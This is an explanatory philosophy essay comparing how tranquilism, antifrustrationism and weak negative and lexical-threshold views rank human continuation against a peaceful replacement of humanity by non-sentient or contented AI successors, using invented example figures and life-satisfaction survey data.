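# How suffering-focused views judge replacing humanity with non-sentient or contented AI successors

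## What is being compared, and what do the four views value?

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views on which reducing suffering, or preventing the frustration of preferences, matters more than creating happiness. Philosophers often discuss these views when asking whether it is good to add happy people to the world, and whether their happiness could make up for the misery of others. The views also apply to a future in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems replace humanity. Human life contains a great deal of suffering as well as happiness, and replacement would end both. The AI systems might feel content, or might feel nothing.

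A being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Almost everyone would agree that a dog with a burnt paw is sentient, while a smoke alarm detects fire and responds to it without feeling anything. Sentience is different from intelligence, so an AI system might plan, negotiate and run a factory better than any person and still feel nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could be sentient, but we can rank the possible futures without settling that dispute if we consider sentient and non-sentient successors separately.

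Some well-known figures expect AI to succeed humanity, and some welcome it. Richard Sutton shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning (Amii, *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner*, 2025). In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans inevitable. He argued that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and go past the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will in time gain resources and power. This argument supports a forecast but gives little reason to think the result would be good or bad. Sutton welcomes succession for separate reasons: he regards the arrival of designed minds as one of the great stages of the universe, thinks people should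 be proud of it, and describes humanity's present situation as "pretty bad". He also wants any change to be voluntary. A National University of Singapore news item, *Experience beats knowledge*, quotes him calling the creation of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good".

In the interview, Sutton makes this case without saying whether the designed minds would feel anything. The utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö is drawn mainly by the successors' happiness. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) quotes him asking why humans should not step down in favour of wiser and happier beings, and imagining a night sky in which every light is "a blissful robot". The essay *Alignment and succession* calls the readiness to let AI take over "successionism" and argues that people can arrive at it by accident. For instance, someone who treats all desires as equally valid has no obvious objection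 when AI researchers get the powerful AI they want and the AI then gets the universe.

### Three futures and a peaceful handover

In the first future, Continuation, humans and their descendants continue to exist. In Non-sentient succession, capable AI systems that feel nothing replace humanity. In Contented succession, sentient beings who never suffer or crave anything replace humanity. These contented successors may also be AI systems, but none of the four views attaches value to what a mind is made of.

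Several writers on the long-term future use "humanity" so broadly that it could include AI successors. Torres (2025) collects examples in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include an AI system built on Earth whether or not it felt anything. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants, provided that their moral status is at least comparable to ours. On definitions like these, AI could replace every member of *Homo sapiens* without humanity going extinct. In what follows, AI successors do not count as human descendants. This is only a choice of wording and leaves open whether the successors matter morally.

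Both successions are peaceful handovers, with no killing or coercion. People now alive live out their lives as the last human generation, and the successors carry on. Torres describes a similar case, in which a superintelligent AI convinces everyone that having children is wrong and humanity dies out over 120 years.

The assumption matters because it removes the most obvious reason for thinking extinction bad. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which a species dies out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows, and sorts views about human extinction into three positions according to where they locate its badness:

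- On equivalence views, all the badness lies in Going Extinct. If people freely stopped having children, and nobody suffered or died early because of it, nothing bad would have happened.
- On further-loss views, Being Extinct is bad as well, because of what the world would then lack, such as future happiness, art, or a finished science. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, saw nothing wrong with celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".
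- On pro-extinctionist views, Being Extinct is better than continuing to exist. Most people who hold such a view still condemn killing as a way of getting there, and some of them deny that an empty world would be good, since the better of two outcomes may still be bad.

If the handover is peaceful, mostly the condition afterwards is left to judge. Torres's three positions still do not settle how to rank the futures, because they concern the absence of humans, and a succession also puts something in their place. Torres does discuss further losses, but mainly in the case of an AI that has no moral value of its own.

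Even if the ending is gentle, Torres points out, people who knew they were the last generation might despair in a way that no ordinary disaster would cause. Torres cites Samuel Scheffler's argument that many would become detached from much of what gives their lives value. The comparison sets this aside by assuming that people now alive feel the same in all three futures. They may still wish that humanity would survive, and a succession frustrates that wish even if it never makes anyone feel worse.

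### Ranking outcomes and permitting acts

Whether one outcome is better than another is a separate question from whether someone may bring it about. For example, most people think it is wrong for a doctor to kill one patient and give the organs to five others, though they can accept that five survivors are better than one.

Consequentialism is the theory that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, defines negative utilitarianism as consequentialism combined with a ranking of outcomes that favours less suffering. One can accept that ranking without accepting consequentialism. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Varieties of minimalist moral views* describes how a suffering-focused ranking can be combined with a duty to do no harm, or with a right to autonomy that nobody may violate for the sake of a better result. Since the 1950s, critics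 have charged negative utilitarianism with commending the destruction of the world. As Knutsson notes, that charge concerns acts of killing, while the comparison here concerns only how good the outcomes are.

So if one of the four views ranks a succession above Continuation, it does not follow that anyone is permitted to bring the succession about, or that a person who holds the view must want it, all things considered. Other values or duties may count against it.

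### What the four views value

**Tranquilism.** Gloor (2017) proposes in *Tranquilism* that an experience is as good as it can be if and only if it contains no craving, meaning a consciously felt need for one's present experience to change. On this view, fewer and weaker cravings are better, and extra pleasure does not improve a moment already free of craving.

**Antifrustrationism.** Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, gives this name to the view that a satisfied preference is no better than no preference, while a frustrated preference is worse than either. A preference is frustrated when what is wanted does not happen. On this view, less frustration is better, whether or not anyone notices it or feels bad.

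On **weak negative views**, happiness is good and suffering is bad, but suffering has more weight. In the simplest version, the value of an outcome is *H* − *wS*, where *H* is total happiness, *S* is total suffering and *w* is a fixed number greater than 1.

**Lexical-threshold views** hold that happiness can outweigh ordinary suffering, but that some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. The simplest value rule ranks outcomes first by extreme suffering, meaning suffering at or above the threshold, and uses happiness and milder suffering only to break ties.

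"Lexical" comes from the way a dictionary orders words: the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, gives an exact definition of a lexical-threshold view for comparing populations. Take any population *X*, and any group *Y* of additional people whose lives are all worth living. The group may be as large as one likes and the lives as good as one likes. On the view that Mogensen defines, there is some level of lifetime suffering, *L*, so low that

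*X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + [*L*],

where ≻ means "is morally better than" and [*L*] stands for one person whose life is at that level. Adding the happy group along with a single tortured life always makes things worse. Mogensen derives this view from premises that many people find plausible, without endorsing it, and stresses that it is a claim about value which does not by itself tell anyone what to do.

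Ord instead defines the threshold as an amount of suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh. That amount might be spread over many people, while Mogensen's threshold applies to one person's life as a whole. A life with an hour of agony and sixty good years could cross one threshold but not the other.

Ord's classification of negative utilitarianism into four strengths also helps to place the four views. On the absolute version, only suffering counts. On the lexical version, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, even a pinprick. On the lexical-threshold version, only suffering beyond a certain point has this priority. On the weak version, some amount of happiness, perhaps a vast amount, would always outweigh a given amount of suffering.

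Writers also use "strong" and "weak" more broadly. For Knutsson (2016), a strong negative view typically gives weight only to suffering, and a weak one gives weight to both happiness and suffering, so a lexical-threshold view counts as weak. Knutsson draws one such view as a line that slopes down as suffering grows and at some point drops vertically. Here "weak negative view" has Ord's narrower meaning, because how one ranks the three futures may depend on whether a large amount of happiness can outweigh the suffering or no amount can.

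Tranquilism is a strong view as far as experiences are concerned. The top of its scale is freedom from craving, with no positive range above it. Gloor presents it as an account of how good or bad experiences are, not as a complete moral theory, and allows that other things, such as people's goals, may also matter and may override its ranking.

Antifrustrationism is one-sided in the same way, but it concerns preferences. Preferences and cravings both involve wanting something, but Gloor explains that a preference can persist while a person is asleep, whereas a craving exists only while someone feels it. A woman who wants her novel to outlive her may die happily believing that it will. If the last copy burns the following week, her preference is frustrated, even though she never had a craving.

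### The example in numbers

The table uses invented figures for each future, not forecasts, so that all four views can be applied to the same case.

| | Continuation | Contented succession | Non-sentient succession |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Happiness | 1,000 | 400 | 0 |
| Suffering (also the figure for cravings) | 130 | 0 | 0 |
| Part of that suffering that is extreme | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Frustrated preferences of future people or contented successors | 300 | 0 | 0 |
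| Unmet AI goals, which may or may not count | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Present people's frustrated wish that humanity survive | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The first three rows use one scale for happiness and suffering, and the 130 units of suffering include the 30 units of extreme suffering. Applying Mogensen's version of the lexical-threshold view also requires assuming that at least one person bears enough of the extreme suffering to put their whole life below the threshold. The contented successors don't suffer, but they have less total happiness than future humans would have.

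The last three rows use a separate scale for frustrated preferences. The figures in those rows can be added together, but adding them to the suffering requires deciding how much frustration is as bad as a given amount of suffering. The 100 unmet goals are listed separately because it is uncertain whether a system that feels nothing has preferences in the sense that antifrustrationism requires. The table leaves out everyone who is neither human nor a successor, such as wild animals, which amounts to assuming that a succession makes no difference to them.

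Treating cravings as equal to suffering is a simplification. Gloor counts even the faint irritation of an uncomfortable shoe as a craving, and few people would call that suffering. Pain can also occur without craving, as in patients with pain asymbolia, who report feeling pain without being bothered by it. Cravings are probably more common than suffering in the everyday sense, since small discomforts are so common.

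Putting happiness and suffering on a single scale is a larger assumption. Knutsson points out that "more weight" has a clear meaning only if we can measure both on the same scale, with a true zero, and without our values affecting the measurement. He doubts that this is possible. Two people looking at the same lives might both accept the formula *H* − *wS* but disagree about whether to enter 130 or 260 for the suffering, and there would be no way to tell whether they disagreed about the facts or about how much suffering matters. Knutsson adds that the problem is just as serious for anyone who wants to give happiness and suffering equal weight.

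## Does tranquilism see a difference between successors who feel nothing and successors who are content?

Tranquilism is a theory of the value of experiences, and successors who feel nothing have no experiences to evaluate. Comparing them with contented successors therefore requires an additional claim. Gloor adds one that, combined with tranquilism, implies the two successions are equally good, but someone can accept tranquilism without accepting this claim.

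### A scale with a top and no positive side

Hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for someone and only pain is bad, ranks experiences from bad through neutral to good. On Gloor's scale, nothing ranks above freedom from craving, so meditative calm, absorption in a video game and intense pleasure can all tie for the top, though they feel different. On this view, pleasure is useful because it drives out itches, boredom and worry, and someone with nothing bothering them doesn't need it.

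According to Gloor, cravings arise in two ways. A person may turn their attention to an experience they aren't having, as when a smoker thinks of a cigarette, or may find something unwelcome in their present experience, from a pinching shoe to agony they would do anything to end. Both are bad because the person does not accept the present moment as it is. The object of the craving makes no difference. Someone at work who longs to be at the beach may fall into an enjoyable conversation with a colleague and forget about the beach. The craving is then gone, and under tranquilism no problem remains, even though the wish never came true. Preferences work differently, since a woman who wants a university degree does not get one by ceasing to think about it.

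Gloor separates need-based desires from reflection-based ones. Need-based desires are cravings, which we cannot help feeling. Reflection-based desires come from thinking about our goals, as when someone decides to eat healthily, and they need not involve any discomfort. Looking forward to a holiday isn't a craving either, because the person planning it already feels good. Gloor finds it plausible that such anticipation could be someone's only motivation. If so, contented successors could have projects and run an economy without having cravings.

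Gloor gives the example of someone lying half asleep in bed, completely comfortable, who learns that the most intense pleasure of her life is available nearby. To get it, she must leave the blankets and walk through the cold for a minute. After two hours of pleasure, she will go back to sleep and remember none of it. She might go because she has the goal of experiencing a lot of pleasure, or because imagining it makes her crave it. If neither is true, Gloor thinks it is perfectly fine for her to stay in bed.

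The example makes it plausible that staying is no mistake, but it is less clear that the two hours of pleasure would be worth nothing. People often think it is fine to pass up something good for themselves, and the cold, the sleepiness and the later memory loss all make the offer less attractive. If she could have the pleasure without getting up, and would remember it, more people would probably say that accepting is better, even if they still saw nothing wrong with declining.

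Gloor also appeals to pain asymbolia, a condition in which patients feel pain but are not bothered by it. If we have no reason to spare them this pain, then ordinary pain is bad because of the craving for it to end. This is a good argument about suffering, but it does not support tranquilism's other claim, that pleasure has no value in itself. Someone could accept the argument and still hold that pleasure is good because we want it to continue.

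In reply, Gloor points to the contentment that sleeping pills can bring. People rarely fight off sleep to prolong this contentment, so he concludes that happiness does not always include a wish for more. But perhaps they give in because fighting sleep would spoil the feeling. He adds that even if happiness always included such a wish, we would still have to decide whether fulfilling it is valuable in itself or merely prevents a new craving. That is correct, but it does not settle which answer is right. Gloor accepts that some hedonists could agree with most of his psychology and disagree only about what is valuable.

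### Where the tie comes from

Gloor acknowledges that the definition of tranquilism does not directly address non-consciousness, and he covers it with what he calls a "straightforward extension". Hedonists also need a separate assumption to cover it. As Tännsjö has pointed out, they usually assume that unconsciousness is equal in value to an experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

Applied to the two successions, the argument runs as follows:

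1. An experience is as good as it can be if and only if it contains no craving.
2. The contented successors' experiences contain no craving, and the non-sentient successors have no experiences.
3. As far as experience goes, a state of affairs is flawed only if somebody experiences it as flawed.
4. As far as experience goes, any two states of affairs without flaws are equally good, whether or not anyone is conscious in them.
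5. Therefore, as far as experience goes, the two successions are equally good.

Premise 1 is the definition, premise 2 describes the example, and premises 3 and 4 make up the extension. Gloor moves quickly from the claim that non-consciousness contains no problem to the conclusion that it is among the best states of affairs. That step needs premise 4, which a critic can reject while accepting the definition and even premise 3, because a state that contains no problem isn't obviously among the best.

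Let *c* be the strength of the craving in a moment, and let *k* be the value of a craving-free moment compared with no experience at all. A moment is then worth *k* − *c*, which is highest exactly when *c* = 0, so the definition holds for any *k*. The extension sets *k* = 0. Suppose that Continuation and Contented succession each contain 1,000 conscious moments, and that total craving is 130 in Continuation and 0 in both successions, as in the earlier example.

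| Value of a craving-free moment (*k*) | Continuation | Contented succession | Non-sentient succession |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0, as on Gloor's extension | −130 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −30 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 200 | 0 |

The first row gives the tranquilist ranking. The two successions tie, and both rank above Continuation. The ranking doesn't use the earlier figures for happiness and frustrated preferences.

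In the second row, the contented successors are better than the non-sentient ones, and in the third row, even Continuation is better than Non-sentient succession. So without the extension, the definition of tranquilism does not imply that a future where nobody feels anything is better than a human one.

A critic who sets *k* above 0 does give up something Gloor values, because she must hold that adding contented beings makes the world better. Gloor finds it plausible that creating happy beings is never good in itself. She could instead refuse to choose a value for *k*, arguing that no common scale covers both experiences and their absence. Tranquilism would then not rank Non-sentient succession against the other two futures.

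### How much support does Epicurus give?

Gloor bases the extension on Epicurus, the Greek philosopher who taught that the aim of life is freedom from pain and fear. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition), preserved a letter in which Epicurus argues that death is nothing to us. He reasons that good and evil require sentience, which death ends entirely, and that we never exist at the same time as our death.

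The entry on death in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a well-known reply called deprivationism. On this view, death can harm someone who never experiences being dead, because it deprives her of good things she would otherwise have had. Gloor accepts that this reply looks strong if pleasures are good in themselves. But he argues that if tranquilism is true, no experience is good in itself, so death doesn't deprive her of any experience that is.

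This defends Epicurus from a tranquilist standpoint, but it cannot also support the extension, because it assumes that no experience is good in itself, which already means that a contented moment is worth no more than no experience at all. The definition implies only that no moment is better than a contented one.

Epicurus's premise is weaker than Gloor needs. If good and evil imply sentience, a state without sentience is neither good nor evil, but that doesn't make it one of the best. In the letter, Epicurus also calls health of body and tranquillity of mind the sum and end of a blessed life, and promises that whoever follows his advice will "live as a god among men". His gods, who are immortal and free from trouble, are much like the contented successors. He scorns those who say, with the poet Theognis, that it is good not to be born, and asks why anyone who believed this would go on living.

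Gloor could fairly answer that Epicurus was advising people on how to live, not assessing the value of a world without anyone in it. Knutsson (2019), in *Epicurean Ideas about Pleasure, Pain, Good and Bad*, cites the scholar Julia Annas for the similar point that ancient ethics in general did not aim to produce good states of affairs. But if so, the letter gives little support to either side in a comparison of whole futures.

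### A single craving breaks the tie

If we grant the extension, the tie lasts only as long as the contented successors have no cravings at all. If even one of them is ever bothered by the equivalent of a tight shoe, Contented succession falls slightly below zero and becomes worse than Non-sentient succession, which stays at zero. More contentment elsewhere cannot restore the tie, because contentment never scores above zero.

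The difference would be tiny, and the nearly contented future would still be far better than Continuation, with its 130 units of craving. But a tranquilist choosing between the two successions would be indifferent only if certain that no craving would ever occur. With any doubt, Contented succession has a negative expected value, while Non-sentient succession has an expected value of zero, provided that its members really feel nothing.

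Human experience suggests that complete freedom from craving is hard to achieve. Gloor himself says that states with nothing bothersome in them are rare. In *Undisturbedness as the hedonic ceiling*, Knutsson (2022) lists more than a hundred feelings, such as boredom, tiredness and feeling let down, that an undisturbed experience must lack entirely. He cannot think of a single experience in his life that qualifies. Roger Thisdell, a meditator who believes he suffers far less than most people, also finds some disturbance whenever he pays attention to his experience. Another person Knutsson consulted sometimes notices none, for instance in meditation. Knutsson grants that a few reports do not show much, and people may overlook feelings that are faint or constant. A disturbance also need not be a craving in Gloor's sense if the person feels no need for it to change.

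Designed minds might be less disturbed than ours. Knutsson expects disturbances everywhere partly because feeling insecure or worried may have helped our ancestors watch for threats, and an engineer could perhaps keep a system alert in another way. But *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) describes a difficulty that doesn't depend on evolution. For consciousness to be useful to an AI system, the system must care how its experiences feel, so that it prefers reaching its goals to missing them. Removing its sensitivity to bad feelings could therefore remove the benefit of being conscious.

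The paper also considers a system that identifies with so much that the usual division between a subject and its experiences dissolves. Bad feelings could still occur in it, but with no subject to undergo them, there would be no suffering. A tranquilist could treat this like pain asymbolia and count the system as content, as long as its experience included no felt need for change. Tranquilism would rate contented successors the same as successors who feel nothing only if every contented successor were like this, or had no bad feelings, at every moment.

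### Potatoes, peak experiences and a society with nobody in it

Gloor agrees that eating pizza is more pleasurable than eating potatoes but denies that the extra pleasure always matters. Someone absorbed in a plate of potatoes, with no thought of pizza, may find nothing wrong with the moment. The potatoes look second best only to an observer comparing the two meals from outside, and Gloor thinks the difference in pleasure is in such a case as irrelevant as a difference in endorphins. Epicurus, in the letter that Diogenes Laertius preserved, likewise holds that plain food gives as much pleasure as a costly diet once the pain of want has gone.

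Philosophers who do not focus on suffering share part of this intuition. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes an imaginary man, Stoicus, who feels no sensory pleasure but plausibly has a life high in wellbeing. But the example is a problem for hedonism in general, and tranquilism is only one alternative to hedonism. Stoicus may fare well because he gets what he wants, which would be a positive good.

Gloor's reply explains why the potato eater has no complaint, but it doesn't show that the pizza eater's experience is no better, because someone absorbed in one meal isn't comparing it with another. Knutsson offers a different defence, in response to a similar example. A person who is full, warm and hydrated eats a chocolate and greatly enjoys it, so it seems that she must feel better than before. Knutsson answers that someone can be full and warm and still have disturbances, such as boredom, which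 the chocolate may relieve. He defends the idea that no experience feels better than an undisturbed one, though only as a reasonable contender. If the idea is right, eating potatoes while completely undisturbed already feels as good as eating pizza could, and Gloor has no extra pleasure to explain away.

Holding one's newborn child, or reuniting with the love of one's life after years of forced separation, is harder to regard as no better than quiet contentment. Gloor answers that much of the power of such moments comes from their place in a person's life. If the memories behind the reunion were fake, it might lose a substantial part of its appeal, and what remained would be more like the pleasure of eating pizza. Tranquilism leaves open the separate question of the value of achieving one's goals.

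This is a reasonable answer, but some of the appeal remains. A hedonist can say that the joy of a reunion based on false memories is still worth something. The answer also means that tranquilism may miss much of what people care about when they compare futures, since the contented successors might love one another and complete long projects without changing how tranquilism rates them.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a society with economic miracles and technology far beyond ours, but with nobody conscious to benefit from them. He compares it to "a Disneyland with no children". Replacing humanity with non-sentient AI would create a society of this kind. A tranquilist who accepts the extension will agree that nobody benefits, but won't think this makes the society any worse. They will judge it exactly as good as one full of contented people, and better than ours.

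The reply about potatoes is of little use here, because it depends on how things seem from the inside. Gloor gives the same kind of reply to John Stuart Mill, who thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Gloor points out that the fool does not notice that anything is lacking. But the fool has a point of view from which his life seems fine. Bostrom's society contains no such point of view, so the case for ranking it among the best futures depends on premise 4 alone.

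We can test that premise by imagining that the contented successors live among their machines for a million years, until their experience stops for good and the machines carry on. The extension implies that this change makes the world no worse as far as experience goes. Intuitions about our own case suggest otherwise. In *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, God offers to let you keep the information processing in your mind without the felt experience. You would become a very complicated automaton, which you don't want. The paper concludes that a good life requires felt experience. A tranquilist can reply that your refusal expresses a preference you already have, and that no such preference exists where nobody was ever conscious. This reply weakens the example as evidence against premise 4, but it gives no reason to accept the premise.

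Gloor does defend the more general idea that an empty world could be better than one with a great deal of happiness and a little suffering. Some philosophers dismiss this idea as too counterintuitive. He replies that every judgment about which populations are better will be counterintuitive in some respect, citing impossibility proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. This is a good reason not to reject tranquilism because of one example, but it does not show that calling Bostrom's society one of the best possible futures is less counterintuitive than what rival views imply.

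### Related views

Tranquilism is one of the views that Ajantaival (2023) calls minimalist in *Minimalist views of wellbeing*. On these views, a life goes better only by containing less of what is bad, and nothing is independently good. Ajantaival's summary of tranquilism lists non-consciousness among the optimal states, but it does not distinguish how tranquilism defines an optimal state from which states meet that definition.

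Ajantaival mainly argues against the assumption that enough good can make up for anything bad. If that were true, a life with long periods of unbearable agony and enough pleasure would be better than a completely untroubled life, which many people will find hard to accept. But one can reject the assumption and still prefer contented successors to successors who feel nothing. As Ajantaival notes, some philosophers think that pleasure has value of its own but cannot compensate for suffering. On such a view, if two futures contain no suffering, the one with pleasure could still be better.

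Some minimalist views do not rank the two futures equally. On Thisdell's view, every experience contains some "contraction", a kind of pressure or unpleasantness, and only the complete cessation of experience is free from it. If that is true, fully contented successors are impossible and the non-sentient future is strictly better. Minimalist objective-list views, which Ajantaival also describes, count things such as ignorance or being manipulated as bad for someone whether or not she minds. Contented successors who were deceived about their situation would be badly off in that respect. Non-sentient successors would avoid this harm only if they have no wellbeing to lose.

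Epicureans have to make a similar choice. Scholars distinguish kinetic pleasure, which comes from satisfying a need, from static pleasure, which is having no pain or distress. Knutsson sets out several ways in which static pleasure could be better. It could have positive value while kinetic pleasure is neutral or bad, or it could be neutral while kinetic pleasure is bad. He finds the last option most plausible, and it makes contented and non-sentient successors equal in value. If static pleasure has positive value, the contented successors are better, even though no state is better than being undisturbed.

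A view that counts only conscious interests also leads to the tie. Michael St. Jules considers such a view in *Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities* and compares it to tranquilism. Pleasure and suffering can both matter on this view, but lacking an interest in further pleasure is not a problem, while having an unsatisfied one is. Contented successors have no unsatisfied interest of this kind, and non-sentient successors have no conscious interests at all.

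Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, gives a reason to doubt that aversion is all that counts. Pallies imagines three violinists playing at a party. Newbie would love to have the guests' attention but expects none, Diva takes attention for granted and would hate to be ignored, and Paycheck doesn't care either way. Pallies argues that attention is very good for Newbie but does little for Diva, while being ignored is very bad for Diva but not for Newbie. The attitudes that make things good for us must therefore differ in kind from those that make things bad. A view that counts only aversion can explain Diva's case, but it implies that attention matters no more for Newbie than for Paycheck, since being ignored would upset neither of them.

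The violinists are too engrossed to notice whether anyone is listening, so the example isn't only about how their experiences feel. A tranquilist could say that Newbie gains by achieving a goal, which the theory doesn't cover. But Pallies explains the gain by the pleasure Newbie is disposed to take in having an audience. If that explanation is right, contented successors who take pleasure in their world have something good in their lives that successors who feel nothing lack.

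## Why do weak negative views rarely favour non-sentient successors?

Weak negative views, unlike tranquilism, count pleasure as good in itself. Contented successors therefore add something good to the world, while non-sentient successors add nothing. Non-sentient succession can still rank above Continuation, but only if suffering has a large weight or human life contains little happiness for each unit of suffering.

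On the simplest weak view, a future is worth *H* − *wS*, its total happiness minus its weighted total suffering. If nobody feels anything, both totals are zero, and so is the value, whatever the weight. Continuation scores above zero only if

*w* < *H* / *S*.

Non-sentient succession beats Continuation only when the weight on suffering exceeds Continuation's ratio of happiness to suffering. In the running example, Continuation has 1,000 units of happiness and 130 of suffering, and Contented succession has 400 units of happiness and no suffering.

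| Weight (*w*) | Continuation | Contented succession | Non-sentient succession |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 740 | 400 | 0 |
| 5 | 350 | 400 | 0 |
| 10 | −300 | 400 | 0 |

Contented succession ranks above Continuation once the weight *w* exceeds about 4.6, where 1,000 − 130*w* = 400. Non-sentient succession ranks above Continuation only once *w* exceeds about 7.7, where 1,000 − 130*w* = 0. Someone with a weight of 6 would therefore rank contented successors first, future humans second and non-sentient successors last.

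Non-sentient succession never ranks first in the table, because it scores 0 and contented succession scores 400 at any weight. At a weight of 10, the contented successors could have almost 40 units of suffering and still rank above non-sentient ones, whereas under tranquilism a single craving would rank them lower.

All this assumes that the happiness of beings who would otherwise never exist makes the world better. Some philosophers think that adding happy people is neutral but adding unhappy people is bad. On that view, both successions score 0 and Continuation scores −130*w*, the same order as under tranquilism. Most people do not seem to share this view. In the experiments reported in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), participants judged it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones.

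### How much happiness is there for each unit of suffering?

Ord believes that the average human life has a non-negligible amount of positive wellbeing, but he gives no figure. The broadest data come from the Gallup World Poll, in which people in more than 150 countries rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* (Contestabile, 2022) reproduces the answers from 2005 to mid-2011, which average 5.3.

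To get a ratio from these answers, we must choose which step is neutral. Suppose it is 5, so that someone on step 7 has two units of happiness and someone on step 3 has two units of suffering. A hundred people then have about 97 units of happiness and 64 of suffering, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. If suffering has a weight of 2, a future with this balance is already worse than one in which nobody feels anything. Contestabile uses weights that rise from 1.5 on step 4 to 3 on step 0, and finds that suffering makes up 58.6% of the weighted total.

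The result changes greatly if the neutral step is lower. The ratios below come from the same calculation, using the frequencies Contestabile lists and no extra weight on suffering.

| Neutral step | People below it | Happiness per unit of suffering |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5.3 | 57% | 1.04 |
| 5 | 31% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18% | 5 |
| 3 | 9% | 17 |
| 2 | 4% | 57 |

The last column also gives the weight above which Non-sentient succession wins. Contestabile cites a pilot survey of 128 people, who on average put the point of being neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at 5.3. He reports that the philosopher William MacAskill puts the neutral step much lower, perhaps at 1 or 2. MacAskill has also tentatively suggested that about 10 percent of people have below-neutral wellbeing, according to *Global life satisfaction distribution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That share would put the neutral step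 near 3 in the Gallup data.

Contestabile argues that these figures measure different things. The higher one marks where happiness and suffering balance, and the lower one marks where life becomes preferable to not existing. People may prefer to live even when they suffer more than they enjoy. The choice between the figures therefore depends partly on what *H* includes. If it covers only pleasant feelings, the balance of feelings matters. Ord, however, uses "happiness" for whatever makes life good, and someone who includes friendship and achievement has reason to choose a lower step. Even for feelings alone, the midpoint isn't an obvious choice, because a person can think her life is only halfway to the best she could have and still feel fine on most days.

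The ladder also misses suffering within good lives. Suppose someone's life contains 30 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Her answer reflects the net gain of 20, so the calculation counts her life as 20 units of happiness and no suffering. A weak view that gives suffering a weight of 4 would value the same life at −10. Counting this suffering, along with the happiness that offsets it, would bring every ratio in the table closer to 1. The poll probably also reaches too few people who are homeless, displaced or severely ill, which makes the ratios look better still.

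Asking about moments instead of whole lives avoids the first problem. Fast Company Middle East describes an unpublished survey, reported by MacAskill, in which the psychologists Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene asked 8,500 people at random times what they were doing and how long it would last. The respondents would have skipped about 40% of their waking time. critter.blog's *40% of the average life isn't worth living* (2022) calculates that this is 6.5 hours a day for the average American adult. If every skipped hour were as bad as every other hour is good, the ratio would again be 1.5 to 1. But people might also skip a dull bus ride on which they don't suffer, so the real ratio could be much higher.

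A count of happy people also leaves out how happy or unhappy each person is. In Ipsos' *Global attitudes to happiness and quality of life*, 71% of respondents across 30 countries call themselves happy and 29% unhappy. That is about 2.4 happy people for each unhappy one, but the unhappy people might be much further from neutral than the happy ones.

The weight needed to favour non-sentient successors depends on the neutral step, so the evidence does not show that it must be extreme. If the neutral step is 5, almost any weak view prefers non-sentient successors to a future with the present human balance. If it is 3, the weight has to exceed 17, and few people who hold a weak view would go that high. So the claim that these views rarely favour non-sentient successors over humans depends on a fairly low neutral point, or on the future being happier than the present.

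### What might a long future look like?

There is some reason to expect improvement. According to rough figures from Caviola and colleagues, 1.5 billion of the world's 2.5 billion people lived in extreme poverty in 1950, 2 billion of 5 billion in 1990, and 734 million of 7.8 billion most recently. If everyone in extreme poverty were unhappy and everyone else happy, the number of happy people per unhappy person would have risen from 0.7 to 1.5 to almost 10.

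But poverty is a poor stand-in for unhappiness, as Caviola and colleagues point out, and people's ratings of their own lives have not risen steadily as poverty has fallen. The average Gallup score was 5.3 in the early polls, 5.1 by 2019 and 5.4 in 2023–2025. In 15 of the 20 countries that Ipsos first surveyed in 2011, people were less happy 14 years later. Rising incomes may therefore improve the ratio less than we would expect from the poverty figures.

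Forecasts for the very long run are more speculative. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) expects that if humanity survives this century, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. He expects this shortfall to come mainly from missed opportunities, with people creating bad things less often than they fail to create good ones. A future could fall far short of the best and still have a high ratio of happiness to suffering.

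MacAskill also mentions a draft estimate that, given our uncertainty about morality, bad things deserve roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of good ones. Both break-even points in the running example fall within this range. At a weight of 4, Continuation scores 480 and comes first, while at 10 it comes last. Someone who accepts a weight of 10 would prefer Continuation to Non-sentient succession only if they expected more than ten units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Nobody can forecast the ratio that precisely, and the suffering of animals and digital minds, which the example leaves out, could change it greatly.

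The size of the future can matter as well as the ratio of happiness to suffering. Ord's definition of a weak view allows the exchange rate to vary, so each further unit of suffering might take more happiness to outweigh. In an essay in the same series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss views on which the value of happiness approaches a ceiling while the badness of suffering keeps growing. Suppose the ceiling is 2,000 and suffering has a weight of 2. If Continuation were ten times larger, with 10,000 units of happiness and 1,300 of suffering, it would score 7,400 on the simple formula. With the ceiling, it scores at most 2,000 − 2,600 = −600, so Non-sentient succession scores higher even though the weight is low and the ratio is unchanged.

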